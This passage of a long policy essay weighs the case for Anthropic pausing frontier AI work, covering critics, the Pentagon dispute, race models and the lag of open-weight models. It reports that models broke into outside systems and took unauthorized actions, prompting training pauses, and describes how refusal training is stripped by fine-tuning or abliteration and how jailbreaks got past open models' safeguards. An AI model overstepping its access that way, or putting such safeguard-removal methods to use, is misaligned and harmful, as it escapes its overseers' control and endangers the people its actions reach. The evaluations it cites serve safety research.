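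Two senior researchers who still work at Anthropic agreed with parts of this. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

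Coxon is only one person, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. But if Coxon is right, the two companies differ more in what their employees believe than in how fast they build. The replacement argument holds only if those beliefs change what the company does. Two of Anthropic's senior researchers were able to say such things in public weeks before its stock market listing and keep their jobs, which counts slightly in the company's favour.

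In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* made the broader accusation that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakens its pledges and lobbies for regulation that serves its own interests. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

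*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges by the Center for AI Safety against Anthropic, which are that it warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is plainly true. The signatories also wrote that Anthropic had weakened its pledges "quietly". That is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained. The word fits May 2025 better, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard took effect.

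The first charge doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can sincerely believe that a technology is both dangerous and profitable. But going public adds to the pressure, because investors who bought shares partly because of self-improvement will expect Anthropic to pursue it and would lose money if it later paused.

Some of the signatories have competing interests, though that doesn't make the charges less accurate. One co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised the company.

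### Mythos and the Pentagon

Anthropic has also made choices that are hard to explain if it cares only about winning. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, in April 2026 the company kept its Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at finding security holes, and offered it to around forty companies instead. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public.

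Anthropic must have lost a good deal of sales by holding back Mythos, the best model in the world, for two months. The restriction also brought publicity and gave defenders time to fix their software. Anthropic kept most of its technical lead because it continued to use the model itself.

The dispute with the Pentagon was riskier. The Defense Department wanted AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. More than 60 OpenAI employees and 300 Google employees signed a letter asking their employers to support Anthropic's position, according to *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a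 supply chain risk, which threatened its business with every military contractor.

Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, although OpenAI had accepted the wording about lawful purposes. He later admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In this small example of replacement, a careful company refused, and its most likely successor took its place the next day on terms that were at least somewhat looser.

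Anthropic's refusal came two days after it dropped its pledge to pause because rivals would not match it. It kept its two limits even though rivals did not insist on them. The contract was worth up to $200 million, a small part of Anthropic's revenue, but the label put far more at risk. One plausible explanation is that Anthropic will accept a large commercial loss for a principle but will not accept falling behind the leading developers. If so, the replacement argument has changed which principles Anthropic is willing to compromise on.

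The two limits were also narrow. On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people, most of them children. The Washington Post reported that American forces were using Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting system, to help identify and rank targets in the campaign. A preliminary military inquiry reportedly blamed outdated intelligence for the school strike, and the public evidence doesn't show whether Claude had any part in selecting the school as a target.

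Anthropic's exceptions would not have prevented this use, whatever Claude's part was, because people still approved the targets. Amodei had said the company never objected to particular military operations. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that by June, Anthropic had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive hacking. The refusal in February was evidence that Anthropic would accept losses for a principle, but it did not amount to caution about military AI in general.

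### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some training in the summer after discovering that its models had broken into outside systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the pause lasted several weeks and that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose one, after OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. OpenAI had done much the same, so the episode shows that both companies will pause in response to a danger they have seen, but it is little evidence that either is more careful than the other.

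The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November went further because no incident had forced them. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that this was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

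Two groups estimated how long these steps would postpone more powerful AI.

| Step | Postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | AI Futures Project |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | AI Futures Project |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | AI Futures Project |
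| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The AI Futures Project's figures, published by Lifland, are medians of wide ranges. The estimate for the pretraining delay is small because the delay happens once, and Anthropic's staff can still improve their methods, run smaller experiments and use the models they already have. The next model starts late but benefits from six more weeks of work. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

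The 14-day wait has a larger effect because the forecasters assume that it applies to every new model while AI is automating research. Each model arrives late and then helps to build the next one, which arrives later still. The delays add up, so the estimated delay is longer for later milestones, rising from two weeks for automated research to more than five weeks for superintelligence.

This also explains most of the difference between Lifland's result and the one in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, but Gould and Bostock measured the delay to a later milestone. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because a mistake in the model would affect both. Gould and Bostock explain that even a 60-day wait delays ASI by only about four months because researchers keep working with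 the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

If Anthropic waits alone, the benefit to the world is probably smaller than these estimates. OpenAI could reach each milestone first, so Anthropic's wait could delay it by at most the length of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

However, a few days' delay is a poor measure of Anthropic's care. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and it was worthwhile if it makes the weights harder to steal. A fairer test would be whether Anthropic has met its own standard by January and, if it has not, whether it extends the delay. The embedded METR team may be able to find out.

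The estimates matter for judging how much Anthropic sacrificed. Six weeks is between a third and two thirds of its estimated lead over OpenAI. But if research continues and the next model loses only a few days of progress, Anthropic gives up much less of that lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its chips for later stages of training, and outsiders can't yet rule that out. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

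In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit to being wrong about the new policy if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Mowshowitz (2026) still concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost to itself and sometimes doesn't. The November delay is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will slow down without being forced to, but it lasted about as long as a company can stop without much danger of losing first place.

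## What a safety-focused developer does to its rivals

Anthropic and its competitors have changed each other. The replacement argument's fourth premise is that Anthropic doesn't make its rivals so much faster or more careless that they cancel the benefit of its own care. Anthropic makes a stronger claim. In November Amodei said the founding idea was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company, partly through the "race to the top". Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so leads others to run both races.

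### Practices that spread

The table gives the dates on which developers adopted three practices that Anthropic took up early.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | Google DeepMind in May 2024; Meta and xAI in February 2025 |
| Filters against biological misuse | Published a method in early 2025; used it on Claude Opus 4 in May | On o3 in April 2025 | xAI by August 2025 |
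| Public description of how models should behave | May 2023, with a much fuller version in January 2026 | Part of its guidelines in February 2023, a full "Model Spec" in May 2024 | Google DeepMind listed rules for a research chatbot in September 2022 |

Safety frameworks are Anthropic's best evidence that it influences its rivals. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months", though that is generous for Google, which took eight months to OpenAI's three. But METR was also promoting the idea, and before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their policies on such frameworks. Google published its framework four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to write one. Most of the 11 companies that Williams and Freund count as followers adopted frameworks after that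 promise, and laws in California, New York and Europe later made them compulsory for large developers.

So OpenAI may well have copied Anthropic's framework, while governments pushed most of the other companies to adopt theirs. Anthropic still deserves some credit for that push, because governments can more easily ask companies for something that one of them has already done. The competitor clauses in these frameworks also spread.

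The case that rivals copied Anthropic is weaker for biological filters. OpenAI put a monitor for biological and chemical threats on o3 a month before Anthropic switched on its own filters. Both companies had planned since 2023 to add safeguards when their models became dangerous enough, and their models approached that point at about the same time, so they probably adopted filters independently. A company can also have a filter that works poorly, as FAR.AI showed by easily jailbreaking Grok.

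No developer clearly led on behaviour specifications. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, about nine months after Anthropic published Claude's. xAI was more likely reacting to embarrassment than following Anthropic's example, since it began in the week that Grok kept bringing up "white genocide".

The clearest case of copying came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let in embedded evaluators and Sam Altman answered the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. By early December, however, the practice had apparently still not spread.

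Anthropic concedes that another part of its plan mostly failed. It had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests couldn't show whether models had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

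### Did Anthropic make its rivals hurry?

The best evidence that a safety-focused developer sped up a rival concerns ChatGPT. According to a Reuters report reprinted by Inside Retail, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. It rushed in response to a product that wasn't public, since Anthropic had trained the first Claude early that year and held it back to do safety research.

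Four people familiar with the events gave Reuters this account, and it is specific enough to take seriously. It implies that Anthropic brought forward ChatGPT's release by three or four months. This probably affected the technology less than it affected money and attention, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and had two chat projects under way. ChatGPT's success set off the investment boom and led Google to rush out its own chatbot, though the boom would presumably have come in the spring of 2023 anyway.

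The evidence since then is thinner. Reuters reports that OpenAI put more resources into Codex, its coding product, after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. This could matter a great deal because companies also use coding agents to automate AI research. But OpenAI had announced its goal of an automated AI researcher by October 2025, so Anthropic's success may have raised the priority of that work without giving OpenAI the idea. OpenAI has also put pressure on Anthropic. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

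Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI ranking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. GPT-6.2 Astra followed Fable 5.2 by about a week. A flagship model takes more than a week to train, so quick follow-ups like this are evidence about when companies release models they already have. The danger is that a company cuts short its last weeks of testing to release sooner.

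There seems to be no good public estimate of how much Anthropic has added to its rivals' spending. Anthropic could have slowed its rivals somewhat in the short run, because chips and experienced researchers are scarce and it uses a lot of both. Over several years, its demand gives manufacturers a reason to build more chips, which offsets some of this slowdown.

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman separates two questions that critics often confuse: whether adding Anthropic to the race made it more dangerous, and whether removing Anthropic now would make it safer. The analysis here keeps the assumptions of the earlier table, with every team knowing how far along the others are.

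| Race | Risk if rivals are half hostile (e = 0.5) | Risk if rivals are completely hostile (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 42% | 67% |
| Three teams | 53% | 75% |
| Three teams, after the leader drops out | 53% | 75% |

Adding a third team raises the average risk by 8 to 11 percentage points. If the leader then drops out, the average risk stays at the three-team level because, with capabilities spread at random, the average gap between second and third place is the same as between first and second. The leader gains more room to be careful only if the second-placed team drops out.

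The model is crude, but it suggests that the concern about Anthropic speeding up the race is a stronger argument against having founded it than for pausing it while it leads. The Epoch scores in November fit this. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points and OpenAI led Google by three, so with Anthropic out of the race, OpenAI would have had a smaller lead than Anthropic did.

The model also complicates a suggestion by Mowshowitz, who points out that Amodei admits a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei does say in a footnote that the method works without the lead, though less powerfully. In the model, however, a close second is the worst position for everyone's safety because it makes the leader hurry. A developer that wanted to set an example without adding pressure would have to stay well behind.

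### The letter, the September call and the standards body

Anthropic also tries to influence rivals through politics. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,386 signatures at a later count. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were requesting the means to slow down later, and signing the statement committed nobody to doing so.

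The request is less impressive than the list of people who signed it, which includes Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Thirteen of the first 20 people listed work outside Anthropic. The signatures are good evidence that senior people at the likely successors share Anthropic's worry, but poor evidence that they got it from Anthropic, since Legg was warning about the dangers of advanced AI years before Anthropic existed.

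The effect of Amodei's September essay, which took its title from the statement, is also easy to overrate. Altman said in his reply that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane added that the three companies did not need an exemption from competition law to do this. The attack on Hugging Face probably did more to change minds at OpenAI than anything Amodei wrote, though the essay led rival chief executives to commit themselves in public within a day.

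The three companies are now planning a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and this time the example came from a rival, Google DeepMind. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea's public origin to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed an American-led body on 14 July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies were discussing one before the essay appeared.

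*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a self-regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, and could start by early 2027. The companies have not said how it would enforce those standards. They first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, and reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

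The body's membership is roughly right for a short pause, since OpenAI and Google are by far the most likely successors. But the organisers don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to smaller competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race.

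### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), it would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

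Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, and finds it weaker on several points:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.
- The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and its users, with no matching instruction to weigh the harm of leaving it on sale.
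- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated research. But OpenAI, the lab most likely to replace Anthropic, had said publicly in September that it favoured the Obernolte and Trahan bill, so in this case it backed the stronger proposal.

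The draft fits a kind of regulatory capture in which a large company accepts a weak law that protects it from stronger ones. It fits less well with the usual charge, that Anthropic wants rules so burdensome that smaller rivals can't comply, because self-certified audits would be cheap. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic feared the government's power over Anthropic more than the government's inability to restrain everyone. That fear was understandable after the events of June, but it is an awkward motive for a company that asks the public to trust its advice on regulation.

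Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company would eventually like to see. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the wording on state laws. In December, Amodei conceded that the company should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill and that the draft's limits on state law were too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said Anthropic would support laws containing the measures in his November essay, including waiting periods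 for recursive self-improvement, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum.

Those measures would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture if the company really lobbies for them. Anthropic may not have enough influence to get them passed, though. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

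### What would survive a pause

Anthropic's supporters argue that being at the frontier gives a developer influence in Washington. They have some evidence, since the White House asked the three leading developers to agree on standards. But METR helped invent safety frameworks without training a frontier model, and Sutskever's name appears near the top of the July statement although his company isn't among the leaders on the public indices. People listen to experts who know how these systems work, and that knowledge stays current for a while.

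After a three-month pause, Anthropic would still have its published methods, its place in the standards talks and nearly all its knowledge. It might gain credibility, because giving up the lead is harder to dismiss as marketing than publishing an essay. The laws that grew out of safety frameworks would stay in force whatever it did. It would attract recruits somewhat less easily. After a two-year pause, the loss of influence would be serious, because Anthropic would be advising on systems unlike any it had built.

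For a short pause, the fourth premise involves two fairly small quantities that nobody has measured. An earlier guess for the added risk from a change of leader was about one percentage point. If losing Anthropic's example for three months added another 0.2 points, the premise would fail only if Anthropic's pressure on its rivals was adding more than 1.2 points over the same period. One launch brought forward in 2022 and a shift of resources to Codex are far from enough to establish that, but they don't rule it out.

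Anthropic's stronger claim, that its presence makes the whole industry safer, is plausible for safety frameworks but unproven beyond them. If OpenAI keeps its promise to admit embedded evaluators, they could check part of this claim directly by comparing how long OpenAI tests its models soon after an Anthropic release with how long it tests them at other times.

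## Open-weight successors and the loss of any later pause

The fifth premise of the replacement argument is that the losses from pausing are permanent. This is doubtful for a company that drops to second place, since companies often regain the lead. It is more plausible for the world as a whole if the developer that takes the lead publishes its model's weights. Anyone could then download the most capable model, and it would stay in use even if every company paused.

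Open-weight models have not reached that point, and they could take the lead only if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped or slowed down. The premise in this form is therefore an argument against a joint pause that excludes open-weight developers, rather than against a pause by Anthropic alone.

### Why nobody can recall a release

OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently gives up this option when it publishes a model's weights. People can share copies and run them on private computers, where the developer can't see their requests, ban them or add a filter.

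Refusal training stays in the published weights, but anyone who has them can remove it. They can train the model a little more on examples of obedient answers, or use a method called abliteration, which finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Both methods need only a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the original training.

Mistakes also last longer in open-weight models. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found that an old, publicly known jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI or Anthropic could block such an attack for all their users at once. DeepSeek can fix it only in a new release, and copies already downloaded will stay vulnerable.

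A model's size offers some protection for a while. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so its weights fill 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per parameter. Most people would have to rent servers to run it, and governments could press cloud companies not to host it. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

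After such a release, governments could still stop progress beyond the released model, even though they could not withdraw it. Training a stronger model still takes a large data centre, which governments can find. The exception is a released model that can do most of the work of AI research, because anyone with enough chips could use it to keep improving AI during the pause.

### How far behind open models are

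Raschka measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Others have made similar comparisons with different tests. Epoch AI has measured the gap both in general (Edwards and Emberson 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*) and in cybersecurity (Lee and Barry 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI has also published an estimate for cybersecurity, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published one for DeepSeek.

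| Tests, 2026 | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General index, December | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | Raschka |
| General index, January to May | Best open models | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Cybersecurity index, October | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks, July | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
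| Nine tests in five fields, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |

Some of the variation depends on when the lag is measured, because it grows each day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and over the next 29 days the lag grew to 93 days.

The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds.

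*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private figures are probably more accurate. Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. Three months therefore probably understates the real gap.

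In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index, just above GPT-5.4, released in March, and just below GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Amodei's May estimate that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In October GLM-5.3 had still not quite matched the April version of Mythos, so the lag was still just within his range.

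### How long a pause would let an open model overtake

If every closed developer stopped and open developers kept up their present speed, an open model would catch up in about the length of the current lag. That is roughly three months on Raschka's index, six or seven months in cybersecurity, and eight months if CAISI's figure still holds. If the closed developers slowed to half speed instead, catching up would take twice as long.

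Actual release dates would shift this a little. Raschka found that several flagship open models were about two to six months behind when they came out. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so with the same lag an open model would match it between January and May 2027. An open model would probably catch up during a six-month joint pause, at least on general tests, but not during a six-week one. A two-year pause would leave an open model in the lead for well over a year.

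Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect this even sooner. Using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, it estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, but that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, while that of closed models doubles every 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months even without a pause. But METR's measure has become very imprecise for the best models, and Edwards and Emberson found that the general gap had widened from three months to four since October 2025. So it is safer to assume a roughly constant gap.

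### If open developers depend on the leaders

The main objection to the premise is that open-weight developers follow the leading labs and may slow down without them. They can train their models on outputs from the leaders' models, which is called distillation, and they learn what is possible from each new release.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let L be the lag in months and c the share of open developers' progress that comes from learning from the leaders. Assume that this learning shrinks in proportion to the gap, because a model has less to teach a rival that is nearly as good. If the leaders stop, the remaining gap g, measured in months of progress at today's speed, closes at a rate of

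(1 − c) + c × g/L

and reaches zero after (L/c) × ln(1/(1 − c)) months. After that, the open developers have only their own research, so they move at 1 − c of their old speed.

| Share of progress learned from leaders | Months to draw level, 3-month lag | Months to draw level, 6½-month lag | Months of progress beyond the paused models after two years, 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6½ | 21 |
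| 50% | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 75% | 5½ | 12 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 17 | 2 |

Dependence on the leaders does little to stop open developers from catching up, because they can keep learning from the paused models, which remain on sale. That dependence matters much more once they have caught up. If open developers owe 90% of their progress to the leaders, the frontier would barely move during a two-year pause by everyone else.

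Nobody has measured c. Kimi K3's uneven performance is one sign that it is high. The model was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index but did far worse than the best American models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation, which would make sense because closed models often refuse to help with attacks and so give a copier few examples. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put less work into hacking. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up", though they could also lag because their developers have fewer chips.

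GLM-5.3 is evidence on the other side. By Z.ai's figures it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security holes, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A developer that could only imitate would be unlikely to beat the originals at a skill they guard so closely. (Refusals may have lowered the American scores.)

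A share of about half seems a fair guess. Open models would then catch up after four to nine months and continue to improve at half their present speed. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect a slower loss, but not to dismiss the danger. It would nearly defeat the premise only if the share were closer to 90%.

The premise also assumes that open developers would keep publishing once they were ahead. A company can more easily justify publishing weights when it is behind and needs users to try its models. Alibaba and Meta already publish only some of their models. China's government might also object to giving away the best model in the world. So even a long joint pause could end with a closed Chinese model in the lead. That would be alarming for other reasons, but its developer could still stop.

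### How careful the open developers are

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's safeguards responded more to a request's wording than to its danger. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and sent the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's code without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

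DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

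| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Chrome flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run any code it liked | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the table compares ability rather than care. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards.

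Z.ai did hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time. In August it offered the model only to selected security partners, and Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that it was delaying the weights to complete safety work. OpenAI had also delayed earlier open models. It published GPT-2 in stages over about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, and in July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model for about a month of further safety tests. There seems to be no public case of a leading open developer permanently withholding a finished model's weights because they were too dangerous.

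Z.ai's delay was a sign of care, but the results were poor. Z.ai had released the weights by late September, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but other testers were also worried. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 complex attacks at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignore instructions.

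### What a released model has done so far

Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers add security fixes to its public code before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the hole it closes. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks only required a user to visit a web page.

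In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. A wave of newly disclosed security holes and reported hacks, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert nervously stood by most of the argument and pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

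If Lambert is right, the public can tolerate some irreversible releases, and the fifth premise is less damaging than it appears. But this evidence is about hacking, where companies can repair their software. Nobody can protect people from a new pathogen in the same way, so a model that could help make one would be much worse to release.

Closed developers' lead over open ones also gives defenders time. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can no longer keep hacking abilities like those of Mythos out of the wrong hands. Fasano and colleagues reply that Anthropic's restricted release of the model let trusted partners find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. A joint pause would not shorten this head start for abilities that closed models already have. But if open models overtook closed ones, the next dangerous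 ability would appear first in a model anyone could download, and defenders would have no head start.

### The case for open weights

People who favour open weights point to their benefits and don't see releasing them mainly as a failure of caution. AISI, which warns about the risks, also says that an organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Open models can also be cheaper to run. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. People can also use open models without asking a company's permission. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East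 Africa diagnosing cassava disease on phones without a signal.

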